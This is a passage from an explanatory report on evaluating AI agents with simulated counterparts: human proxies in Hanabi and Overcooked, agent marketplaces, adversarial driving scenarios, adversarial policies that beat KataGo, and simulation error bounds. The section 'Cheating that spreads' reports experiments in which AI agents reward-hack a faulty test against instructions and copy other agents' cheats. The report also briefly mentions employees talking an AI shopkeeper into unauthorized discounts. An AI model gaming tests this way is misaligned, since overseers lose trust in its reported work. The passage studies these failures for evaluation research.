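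A clumsy partner limits how well any teammate can do, so Wang and colleagues divide the agent's score by that of a specialist trained for that partner. If p_c is the specialist for partner c, the measure is

J(p, c) / J(p_c, c)

An agent's score with a partner is divided by the score of a specialist for that partner, so an agent that earns 54 points where the specialist earns 60 gets 0.9. By this measure, existing methods did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Wang and colleagues think the training populations may have contained too few kinds of expert.

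### Human proxies for Hanabi

Developers who care about how an agent works with people can also test it with human proxies, which are agents trained on records of human play. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built four of them for Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own and relies on hints from the others. A team can score up to 25 points, but three mistakes end the game with a score of 0. Success depends heavily on shared conventions about what hints mean. If one player hints at a red card to mean that it should be played now, but the other thinks the hint means that it should be kept, the card won't be played when it should be.

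The researchers started from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live. They first trained a network to predict each player's next move from what that player had seen so far. Networks trained only by imitation played badly whenever a game reached situations unlike those in the training data. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player networks scored 0 in 11.4% and 17.7% of games, and the three-player networks did so in 66.0% and 75.8%.

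The researchers then trained the proxies further by self-play and penalized them for drifting from the imitation policy, the same kind of penalty Cornelisse and colleagues used for their humanlike drivers. Afterward, each of the four proxies scored 0 in fewer than 0.4% of games, and their average scores rose to between 20.9 and 23.0 points.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in three ways that the proxies still played like people:

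- **Playing with the imitators.** The proxies usually coordinated well with the original imitation networks, although some games still collapsed to 0.
- **Predicting human moves.** On games kept out of training, the two-player proxies' first choice matched the human move 63% of the time. Before the second stage, the figures were 66% and 71%.
- **Style of play.** The two-player proxies gave a hint on 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people. They also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.

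### What might stronger proxies have lost?

In the 3,079 human games the researchers released, the average score was about 23 and the lowest was 13. The frequent zeros were therefore not a human trait, and by training them away, reinforcement learning made the proxies more like people on that measure.

But it rewards a proxy for avoiding any harmful mistake, including the ones people really make. A person may forget a hint from six turns ago or misread an unusual one. If the proxies do this less often, an agent that relies on its partner's perfect memory will do better with them than with people. The drop in move prediction is consistent with the proxies having lost some of these human mistakes, though Hanabi often allows several sensible moves, and a proxy can pick a different one and still be just as human.

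The proxies may also have developed new private conventions, since the second stage was self-play. The penalty discourages them, but it applies only in positions that the proxies reach with one another. An unfamiliar agent may lead the game into other positions, where nothing has kept the proxy close to human play.

The proxies also represent a particular group of people. All the recorded games follow the H-group conventions, a collection of strategies that players on hanab.live learn and combine. People playing Hanabi for the first time would not know these conventions.

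All three checks compare the proxies with recorded games or with networks trained on those games. None of them has a person play with a proxy. Dizdarević and colleagues call that test the ultimate validation and leave it to future work.

To stop developers from training on the proxies, the researchers keep them on a server and allow each registered entry 1,000 games. The first results show that predicting people and playing with them are different skills. A network that imitated only the released games predicted human moves in two-player games better than any other entry, but it averaged 2.1 points with the proxies. Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human data and is designed to avoid private conventions, had the highest two-player score, 21.0. Plain self-play averaged 10.2.

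### Does the ranking hold with people?

Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods by their results with people in two Overcooked kitchens, then ranked them again with each of three kinds of test partner. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between each of these rankings and the ranking with people, which is 1 if the two are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Plain self-play came last in every test, which raises all the correlations, so the table also shows them without it.

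| Test partners | Coordination Ring: five methods | Four methods | Counter Circuit: five methods | Four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Human proxies | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.80 |

Testing with any of these kinds of partner would have shown developers that they should avoid plain self-play, but choosing among the other methods was harder. In Counter Circuit, a method called COLE ranked first with self-play partners but fourth with people, and the method that ranked first with human proxies was third with people. Results with Wang and colleagues' own partners best matched those with people, but with so few methods, a couple of close results could change this comparison a lot.

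Other studies mainly show whether the same method scores highest with different kinds of partner. Kang and colleagues had 40 people play 35 one-minute games each, with agents from seven methods in five kitchens. The participants didn't know which method they were playing with. Their new method scored highest in all five kitchens, both with human proxies and with people, and its agents collided with people least often. Zhang and colleagues tested six methods with 73 people in two kitchens, and theirs came first in cross-play, with proxies and with people.

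*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a study in which 119 people each played with three agents in one of three kitchens. With unfamiliar AI partners, the paper's new agent had scored highest in two of those kitchens. In the third, a version of Forced Coordination, a simpler agent had beaten it by 79 points to 57 when both trained with the same population. With people, the new agent had the highest average across the kitchens, and the differences between the three agents were statistically significant (p = 0.003). Testing with AI partners would therefore have identified the right overall winner, but the average across kitchens doesn't show whether people would also have done better with the simpler agent in the third.

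In all three studies, the winner was the researchers' own new method. A method that won with AI partners but lost with people would have made a less attractive paper, so published results probably overstate how often the same method wins with both. Simmons and colleagues say researchers rarely test directly how well cross-play rankings predict results with people. They plan to test this with 100 participants and the four kinds of agent from their landing game.

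Proxies and held-out partners therefore seem good enough to reject plain self-play and to identify a clear winner. The evidence that they rank similar agents correctly is much weaker.

### A market with agents on both sides

In some jobs the real counterparts are themselves AI agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that researchers, mostly at Microsoft, built to study such cases. Assistant agents shop for customers, and service agents represent competing businesses such as Mexican restaurants. To find somewhere that serves empanadas and has free parking, for example, an assistant searches a catalogue, questions several restaurants, receives order proposals and pays for one. It starts without knowing the restaurants' prices, and the restaurants don't know the customer's budget.

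The best models came close to the ideal result for customers, but only when the search function worked perfectly, and results got sharply worse as the market grew. All the models tended to take the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than making a better offer.

A test with one assistant and one restaurant could not have revealed this, because the assistant would have received only one proposal. A restaurant's developers who relied on such a test might spend months improving their agent's offers when replying sooner would have won more orders.

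The researchers invented the customers' wishes and the businesses' menus. Such a market can use the same models that real shops and shoppers use, but the people those models act for are still simulated.

### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent was given a programming problem with a faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it wrote code specifically to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

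OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put the agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

The presence of other agents can also change which model looks safer. When the record contained no accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated less often than gpt-5.6-terra (9% of cases versus 17%). When it contained one, gpt-4.1 cheated more often (86% versus 58%). Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

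A better test of a single agent would reveal some of this. Vaid traced much of the cheating in new teams, whose records were still empty, to one sentence in their instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Evaluators could also show a lone agent a made-up team record, but if they write the cheats in it themselves, the agent could look far more resistant to copying cheats than it is. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, but copied cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84.

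Evaluators who start each task with a fresh agent could also miss cheating that carries over from one task to the next. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

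To test how far one agent's cheating could spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% at the end. On a second problem, every agent followed the rule, so cheating does not always spread.

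### Testing with the real counterpart

A major advantage of AI counterparts is that developers can sometimes test with the same model the counterpart uses. If a supplier's bargaining agent runs on a model that anyone can use, developers can put that model in the test, and ĉ may be very close to c*. They don't have to predict how it would react to a strange offer, because they can make the offer and observe its response. This also avoids the circularity problem, since somebody else has already built the counterpart.

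However, the match is rarely exact. The supplier's agent also has private instructions, tools and records of past deals, and a different price limit could matter more than a different model. The supplier may also replace the model. Vaid mentions earlier research in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied other agents' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, while in Vaid's own experiments Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. The tasks differed, so the version change may not explain the different results, but a developer who tested with one version shouldn't assume the result applies to the next.

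The mix of counterparts changes as well, and it may include copies of the agent under test. If a share q of the agents it meets are copies, and a share w_k are of type c_k, its expected score over encounters between two agents is

q · J(p, p) + Σ_k w_k · J(p, c_k)

Suppose 10% of the robots in a building are copies of the left-keeping agent from run A, and the rest keep right. Agent A then passes in 10% of its encounters. If it sells well and its share grows to 90%, it passes in 90% of them with the same software, while its right-keeping competitor falls from 90% to 10%. Self-play, which seemed misleading at the start, becomes a good guide to the performance of whichever agent becomes dominant in the building. Developers can report J separately for each type of counterpart and recalculate the total when the shares change.

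This sum works for encounters between two agents, but not for effects that spread through a group. The agents tested in Vaid's networks all ran on gpt-5.6-luna, so the rise to 30% was measured in a population of copies. If a quarter of them had been Claude Opus 5.5 agents, which reported the faulty test whenever they saw an accepted cheat, those reports might have had the same effect as the honest agents' warnings. Developers couldn't work that out from any set of scores for pairs of agents, so they would have to run the mixed network.

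## What does a failure found by an adversarial search prove?

Developers usually want simulated counterparts to behave as real drivers, customers or AI agents would. But a good agent rarely fails among ordinary counterparts, so developers may learn very little from thousands of uneventful runs. They can instead use adversarial scenarios, which are test situations searched for or generated because they make the agent fail. These scenarios are untypical by design, so counting them can't show how often the agent would fail in real use. They can still support the claim that a failure exists, provided the counterparts behave plausibly.

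### Searching for a collision

Most driving methods start from a recorded scene and change what one other road user does. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, describe the general problem. If τ is the recorded path of the other car, the search looks for the change δ that achieves

max_δ H(τ + δ, p), where τ + δ must be a valid path

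H measures how much trouble the new path causes for the tested agent p. For example, H could rise as the two cars get closer.

Path optimisation addresses this problem with a program that calculates how H would change if each point on the path moved slightly, shifts the points a small step in the direction that raises H, corrects any that have become impossible, and repeats. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, combined this with a language model that generates the basic threat, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck. They then adjusted the paths of four of the ten surrounding cars to crowd the tested car and block its view. Three simple driving programs collided in 82% of these scenarios on average. Adjusting six cars lowered the rate to 78.1%, perhaps because so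 much strange traffic made the tested car drive more cautiously.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead of the most direct one. A learning program controls the counterparts and gets a reward for making the agent fail, minus a penalty for every improbable move. In the notation used here, it searches for the rollout that achieves

max Σ_t log ĉ(b_t | h_t), among rollouts in which the agent fails

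Suppose a simulated driver can hit the tested car in two ways. A violent swerve has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A late lane change (1 in 50) followed by sudden braking (1 in 40) has a probability of 1 in 2,000. The method ranks the lane change higher because it is five times as likely. Developers learn which failure to look at first, but not how likely the car is to fail overall, since there may be thousands of less likely ways to crash.

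A third approach takes the other car's every move from a learned traffic model. In *SaFeR*, by Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), the model gives a probability to each of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning every half second. The program shortlists the 20 most probable and picks the one that brings the other car closest to the tested car, provided the tested car can still escape. When the tested car repeated its recorded path, collisions occurred in 20.3% of scenarios with a shortlist of 10 moves and in 76.1% with 20. A shortlist of 50 raised the collision rate only to 79.4%, while the mismatch with recorded speeds tripled.

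A sequence of plausible moves can still be implausible as a whole. If a driver had a 5% chance of drifting towards the next lane in any half-second, whatever came before, six drifts in a row would have a probability of 1 in 64 million. Real drifts are not independent, and the model accounts for earlier moves. But the program always picks the most threatening move on the list, as a driver trying to cause a crash would.

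### A weak player that beats KataGo

Suppose a company claims that its car avoids every collision that a careful driver would avoid. A single plausible counterexample refutes the claim. If a search finds none, the claim may still be false, because the search covered only certain scenes and kinds of behaviour and made only as many attempts as the budget allowed.

The clearest example comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a free program, plays far better than any person. Enthusiasts and professionals had played against it since 2019 without, as far as anyone knew, exploiting a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat it. This adversary played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the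 best human players.

The adversary does this even though it doesn't play Go well and amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning is typically above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't fall until one move before the capture.

A tester therefore doesn't have to match the agent's skill. The adversary only had to be good at reaching one kind of position that KataGo misjudges. It also relied on some of KataGo's skill, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies when planning ahead. Developers can do the same with their own agent, since they have a perfect copy of it. The search still took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

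Once the search had found the weakness, a person could exploit it without help from a program. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

In Go, the opponent's behaviour needs no further justification, because a real opponent could make any legal move. Similarly, if a search finds a message that persuades a shop's agent to give a refund against the rules, a customer could type the same message. The employees who talked Anthropic's AI shopkeeper into discounts didn't need to know how to run a shop.

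### What did KataGo's defences achieve?

Later attempts to repair KataGo show how little a failed search proves. In December 2022, its developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original adversary then lost all 50 of its games against one of the resulting versions, but this showed only that KataGo could resist that adversary. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even though KataGo was now searching much more deeply.

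Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries got past all of them:

- **More training on attack positions.** A new ring attack won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version, at 16 times the search depth used in the 47% result. A different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched less.
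- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** The researchers alternately trained an adversary and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new one won 81% of games against it with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defender.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, a design unlike KataGo's. Ring attacks beat it too.

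During the nine rounds, three of the defenders seemed fairly robust because the adversaries trained against them rarely won. The final adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that these defenders were no more robust than the last defender.

The defences stopped most known attacks and made new ones less reliable when KataGo searched deeply. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI, one new adversary won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 version at a superhuman setting, but 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much.

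Developers of driving programs face the same problem when they train an agent on the failures a search found. After Liu and colleagues did this, one of their programs collided in only 3.1% of test scenes on routes not used in training. But those scenes came from the same eight basic situations as the training scenes, so the result doesn't show how the program would do against a new search.

### Could the car have escaped?

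In traffic, unlike in Go, many collisions a simulator can produce reveal nothing about the tested car. Nie and colleagues describe searches that made other cars spin on the spot, or turn more sharply than any car can, to hit the tested car. Such behaviour is fairly easy to filter out with limits on acceleration and turning.

A physically possible collision may still be unavoidable. Suppose a parked car pulls out 10 m in front of a tested car doing 15 m/s. Even if the tested car brakes immediately at 8 m/s², it needs 14 m to stop. If it has no room to swerve, it will hit the other car, and blaming its software would be a mistake.

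Cui and colleagues try to avoid such cases by estimating whether the tested car still has a way out. They give each moment a value h of −1 if the two cars are more than 0.3 m apart and 16 if they are closer. From situation s, the best the tested car can do is

V(s) = min_π max_t h(s_t)

The maximum is the value at the worst moment of the encounter, and the minimum is taken over every way π the tested car could drive. If V is zero or less, at least one way of driving avoids the collision. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate V from 300,000 simulated encounters. At each step, the program rejects moves that would leave the tested car with no escape, unless every move on the shortlist would.

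To check the filter, the researchers let Diffusion Planner, a learned driving program, control the tested car. It avoided a collision in 86.5% of the filtered scenarios, but in only 52.7% without the filter. Each success proves that the collision in that scenario was avoidable. In the other 13.5% of filtered scenarios, the collision could have been unavoidable or Diffusion Planner could have made a mistake, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

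Proving that a collision was avoidable thus brings back some of the circularity, because the most convincing proof is to have another driver avoid it. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, build this proof into the search. They reward a "teacher" program for creating scenarios in which a "student" crashes but the teacher, put in the student's place, does not. The other cars make the same moves both times, so the teacher and student face the same situation. The teacher must drive better than the student in that scenario, but need not be better overall.

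### Would a careful driver have escaped?

A perfect driver who knows exactly what is coming can avoid collisions that no reasonable person would. A fairer comparison is with the careful and competent driver in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, built a scenario generator called CARS around this idea. After a collision, they run the scenario again with the same path for the other car, but a model of the careful driver controls the tested car's speed. They attribute the collision to the tested car if

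the tested car collides and the careful driver does not

By this rule, the tested car was responsible for 88.7% of the collisions that CARS generated from recordings of city traffic. The figure was 7.3% for STRIVE, an older generator, and 44.8% for the best of the other published methods. The other methods were not designed to produce attributable collisions, so the comparison favours CARS. Even so, a developer who assumed that every STRIVE collision was the car's fault would be wrong about more than 90% of them, because the careful driver couldn't have avoided those either. Apple's researchers had to review 187 collisions by hand to find the five that were their car's fault, and a filter like this could automate much of that sorting.

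Whether a collision is attributed to the tested car depends on the reference model's definition of careful driving. Under two other reference models, the share attributed to the tested car was 79.7% and 97.1%. In 73.8% of collisions, the tested car was responsible under all three models, and these are the best ones for developers to investigate first.

The main reference driver is also very simple. It follows the tested car's original path and can only brake. If it avoids a collision, the far more sophisticated system being tested should have stopped too. But this comparison misses collisions that a person would have avoided by steering. This may be why the attributable share fell to 57.5% at roundabouts, where cars often meet at an angle.

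Another weakness is that the second run is a form of log replay. The other car repeats its path even though the careful driver brakes earlier than the tested car did. A real driver might have slowed down or gone ahead in response, so the rule can give the wrong answer in either direction.

### Likeness to real crashes

Even an avoidable collision may involve behaviour that never occurs on real roads. Stoler, Yang and colleagues (*RCG*, 2025) used real crashes to make adversarial drivers less contrived. They selected about 144 scenes of avoidable crashes from roughly 1,000 surveillance videos and reconstructed the paths of 385 road users. They then trained a network to recognise similar driving behaviour, first on a large set of ordinary recordings and then on these crashes.

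To create a scenario, a prediction model proposes 32 paths for the adversary. The program keeps the six that come closest to where the tested car drove in earlier runs, then picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour. Stoler and colleagues added this step to two existing generators, and both then produced less extreme scenarios. With one of them, the tested driving programs completed 39.1% of scenarios, up from 33.2%. Near misses and glancing blows became more common, and fewer cars drove straight into the side of the tested car.

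The change makes the search less efficient at causing failures, but the failures it does find are more likely to matter. However, real crash data only show how people crash among other people. An automated car that stops unexpectedly or hesitates at a junction may cause kinds of crashes that no camera has recorded.

### Failures on a closed road

Liu and colleagues also staged two of their scenarios with a real automated vehicle on a closed road. In one, a pedestrian suddenly emerged from behind an obstacle. In the other, a scooter accelerated towards the vehicle as it turned left across the scooter's path. They ran each scenario 15 times. The vehicle failed to react to the pedestrian in time in 11 runs (73.3%) and failed to change its path for the scooter in 9 (60%), even though the researchers had limited its speed for safety, which should have made the task easier.

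This is good evidence that situations invented in a simulator can cause trouble for a real vehicle. It is weaker evidence of how well the simulator predicts failures. The researchers do not identify the vehicle, for commercial reasons, so nobody can tell how it compares with others on the road. They also don't report staging any scenarios that the simulator had predicted to be safe. Without such scenarios, a vehicle that reacted badly to almost everything would have produced the same results.

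The trials also don't include a careful human driver facing the same pedestrian and scooter, so it is unclear how many of the failures a person would have avoided. Each scenario was run only 15 times, so the underlying failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 92% for the pedestrian and 32% to 84% for the scooter. These rates apply to situations the researchers arranged, not to ordinary driving.

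### From a failure to a failure rate

A company may want to claim that its car crashes less than once in a certain number of journeys. Crashes found by an adversarial search, however many, don't refute this claim unless the company knows how often real traffic produces such situations. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the crash rate as the probability of a crash when the surrounding vehicles behave naturally, so developers still need realistic counterparts to estimate it.

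The simplest way to estimate a crash rate is to simulate ordinary traffic and count the crashes. If a crash happens in 1 of every 100,000 runs on average, it takes about ten million runs to see 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 10%.

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes the idea as generating more dangerous situations than would naturally occur and weighting each result to correct for this. Let ĉ be the traffic model, q the more dangerous traffic used in the test, and F a number that is 1 if a run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The crash rate is then

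rate = E_q [ F · ∏_t ĉ(b_t | h_t) / q(b_t | h_t) ]

Suppose the crash happens if and only if another driver makes a particular cut-in. The traffic model gives this cut-in a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the developers raise it to 1 in 10. Each crash then counts as 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001 of a crash. In 1,000 runs they see about 100 crashes, which count as 0.01 in total. Dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000. They get about the same precision as before with one ten-thousandth of the runs.

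But the weights come from the traffic model. If real drivers make the cut-in once in 20,000 runs, five times as often as the model predicts, each crash should count as 0.0005. The developers will still use 0.0001 and report a crash rate that is a fifth of the true rate. Running the simulation a million times would make their estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

When evaluators reweight old recordings, the counterpart's policy cancels out of the weights. Here the agent stays the same and the counterparts change, so only the agent's policy cancels out. Importance sampling efficiently estimates how the agent performs with the counterpart model ĉ, but it can't correct for differences between ĉ and real drivers.

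Small errors in the model's probabilities also multiply when a crash takes several moves. If the probability of each of ten moves is 20% too high, the probability of the whole sequence will be more than six times too high. Importance sampling is therefore much more demanding than finding a single failure, because calculating a rate requires developers to know how often real drivers behave in that way, not just that they could.

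The search can also make developers underestimate how often the car crashes. Suppose the car is equally likely to crash because of a cut-in or because of a cyclist running a red light, but the developers make only cut-ins more common. In 1,000 runs they will probably see no cyclist crashes, and their estimate will be half what it should be. One remedy, described in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, is to find the most likely version of each kind of failure and sample around all of them, but this works only for the kinds of failure that the developers have found.

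### Speeding up rare events

Importance sampling is difficult to apply to long drives, because most moves by most vehicles have nothing to do with a crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) offered an influential solution in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They removed uneventful moments from the training data and trained the surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations at the right times. They reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating natural traffic. They also used the method on test tracks, including the University of Michigan's Mcity, with a real car that reacted to simulated vehicles. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), meeting more rare events in less time makes testing much cheaper.

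Other work adapts the test as results come in. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of simulations, shifts the sampling towards those that came closest to failure, and repeats. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extends this method to sequences of decisions. The 2024 paper on adaptive environments continues the work on dense reinforcement learning. CARS and *SaFeR*, by contrast, are designed to find informative failures, and their percentages describe the scenarios they generate, not how often a car would crash on the road.

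All the methods that do estimate a rate need a traffic model that is accurate about very rare behaviour, which few recordings capture. The Waymo data used to train SMART contain about 574 hours of driving, if overlapping clips count only once. A manoeuvre that a car encounters once in 10,000 hours would most likely not appear in them. The model would still give it a probability, but one extrapolated from more ordinary driving, and we can't find out by simulating faster whether that probability is five times too low.

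## What can be guaranteed when the counterpart model may be wrong?

Suppose a shop's recordings cover everything a new agent does in 70 of every 100 chats, and 60 of those 70 end in success. In the other 30, the agent makes an offer that staff never made, such as a partial refund. If customers accept every such offer, the agent's success rate is 90%. If they leave as soon as they see one, the rate is 60%. Both kinds of customer would have produced the same recordings, so no analysis of them can narrow that range.

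In general, let δ be the probability that the agent reaches a situation outside the data. Suppose a counterpart c′ behaves like the real counterpart c* in every recorded situation and makes the agent fail in every other one, as a customer can by leaving. Then c′ fits the data as well as c* does, but the agent fails with it with probability at least δ. A good model may correctly predict how real customers respond outside the data, but the data can't guarantee that it does.

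A simulator that was accurate for one driving policy may be wrong about the next. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye imagine a simulator that predicts a policy's accident probability to within one in a billion. The developers then change the policy, and with a probability of one in 100 million the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. The simulator may not model that confusion. The researchers conclude that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the driving policy.

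Trial and error with the real counterparts may not help either, if they have long memories. Suppose an agent will negotiate with one supplier 100 times and has a 50% chance of opening the first meeting with a threat. The supplier doesn't react at that meeting, but if the agent made a threat, it refuses all 99 later deals. The agent loses 49.5 deals on average, while one that never threatens loses none. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) prove in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that every learning agent has a counterpart like this, because the agent has to open somehow and a counterpart can punish any opening it sometimes chooses.

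A guarantee becomes possible again if the supplier reacts only to the last few meetings. The agent can then stick with each approach until the supplier has forgotten the previous one, and judge the approach by its average result. Arora and colleagues show that the amount the agent loses per meeting, on average, by not always using the best single approach shrinks towards zero. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still assumes that the counterpart has limited memory and a fixed rule for responding, which excludes people whose habits keep changing.

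Every guarantee therefore depends on ruling out some counterparts in advance. Developers can assume that real counterparts are close to the counterpart model or stay within certain limits.

### Counterparts close to the model

Let ε(h) be the error of the counterpart model after history h, measured as the largest difference between the probabilities that c* and ĉ give to any set of next moves. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and an encounter has H steps, then

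|J(p, ĉ) − J(p, c*)| ≤ Σ_t E[ ε(h_t) ], for t = 0 to H − 1

where E averages over the histories that agent p reaches with the real counterparts. This is a form of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002. Ahmed and Khalil (2026), in *Memphis*, prove it by imagining a real encounter and a simulated one side by side:

1. Both start from the same history. As long as the histories agree, the agent sees the same thing in both, so we can let it make the same move.
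2. We can pair the real and simulated counterparts' random choices so that they differ as rarely as possible. At each step, they then differ with probability ε(h_t).
3. The scores can differ only if the histories have separated, and then by at most 1. The probability of separating at some point is no more than the sum of the errors at each step.

With an error of 1% per turn, the simulated and real scores can differ by up to 0.20 over a 20-turn conversation. With 5%, they can differ by up to 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any real score.

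Adding up the errors from each turn overstates the possible gap between simulated and real results, because a simulated conversation can diverge from the real one only once. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) instead tracks how much probability the real and simulated processes still share. If the error at each step is at most ε, they share at least (1 − ε)^H after H steps. With 20 turns and an error of at most 5% per turn, the real and simulated success rates can differ by at most 1 − 0.95^20, or about 0.64. An agent that succeeds in 80% of simulated conversations could therefore succeed in as few as 16% of real ones.

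Such a large gap can occur. Suppose the agent needs 20 turns to finish a return, simulated customers never give up, and real customers have a 5% chance of giving up after each turn. The agent then succeeds every time in simulation but 36% of the time with people.

A guarantee is even harder to get for driving. A 20-second drive has 200 steps, so adding up the errors guarantees a gap below 0.01 only if the average error per step is below 0.00005.

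The errors in the bound are the interventional errors described earlier, and recordings of somebody else's encounters don't provide a measure of them. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the bound that does use recordings. It takes the model's error in situations the recorded policy reached and adds a penalty for how far the new agent departs from that policy.

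With an effective horizon of 20 steps, the penalty alone makes the bound uninformative once the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies exceeds about 0.0003 in any situation. A new agent that asks for the order number 51.3% of the time, where staff asked half the time, already exceeds this limit.

### Two workers in Cairo

Ahmed and Khalil used the lemma to decide what to build their simulation from. In October 2026, they had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol manage two human workers in Cairo over chat. It had five shifts and 7,000 Egyptian pounds to make as many USB desk lamps as it could from parts. It made two, partly because each lamp needed a stand and it bought only one of the five phone stands in a shop, then never found enough others.

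The researchers then turned the first two shifts into a simulated task called Memphis. Another instance of the same model plays the workers, the shops and the rest of the city. This instance works from a file of facts that the real workers observed, such as prices and stock. For things they didn't observe, the file contains values drawn at random from plausible ranges. Because the facts come from Sol's attempt, they should be most complete in the situations Sol tends to reach, which is where the lemma requires accuracy.

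In the simulation, Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial and again bought too few stands. With a page of advice on where to buy parts and who could wire them, it delivered 9.2. Claude Opus 5.5 delivered 2.2 lamps without the advice and 4.6 with it. The simulated failures resemble the real ones partly because the simulation was designed to make stands scarce, as they were for the real workers.

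Ahmed and Khalil split the error at each step into three parts. One is bias, the simulator's departure from the facts it was given. For example, the simulated workers made only trivial mistakes until a separate program began to choose at random when they made more serious ones. Other language models audited every trial for bias. In the final ten trials with Sol, they rated seven fair and two mostly fair. In the remaining trial, a simulated technician refused work that the facts allowed, and according to the audit, this error might well have changed the number of lamps.

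Estimation error comes from having few observations. The real technicians missed a promised time in three of five cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 85%. Narrowing this range to ten percentage points either way would take about 65 cases, or 13 attempts like the one in Cairo.

The audits compare the simulation with the file, so they can't detect errors in the file itself. The technicians who wired the lamps in the final ten trials kept all 20 of their promises because the file mistakenly described them as punctual. Ahmed and Khalil later estimated that, with the advice, Sol would have lost 0.04 lamps per trial to realistic delays if the delays were short, and between 1.2 and 2.3 if they lasted about two hours on the day of collection.

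Coverage error arises in places that nobody observed, such as an invented shop in a district the workers never visited. None of the checks measures it. Without the advice, about a third of the simulator's log entries that named a business included one that neither the workers nor Sol had dealt with in reality. Opus visited such businesses more often, so its score probably depends more on guesses. An agent trained in Memphis would also drift from what Sol did, and the researchers say the simulator would then need new real-world attempts.

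They did not estimate the errors at individual steps, so they acknowledge that the bound gives no numerical guarantee. Estimates would probably not have helped, because each of Sol's final trials involved at least 137 calls to the model simulating the city. If each call is a step, an average error of 1% already makes the simple bound uninformative. They also have no evidence that scores in Memphis predict results with real workers, since they have only one real attempt to compare. Paired real and simulated trials could provide an interval for the gap between simulated and real results without measuring the error at each step.

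### Counterparts within stated limits

Developers can also give up on predicting the counterparts and state what they must not do. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning: they prove that a system has some property as long as its surroundings satisfy certain assumptions. If C is the set of permitted counterparts, the guarantee has the form

J(p, c) ≥ v for every c in C

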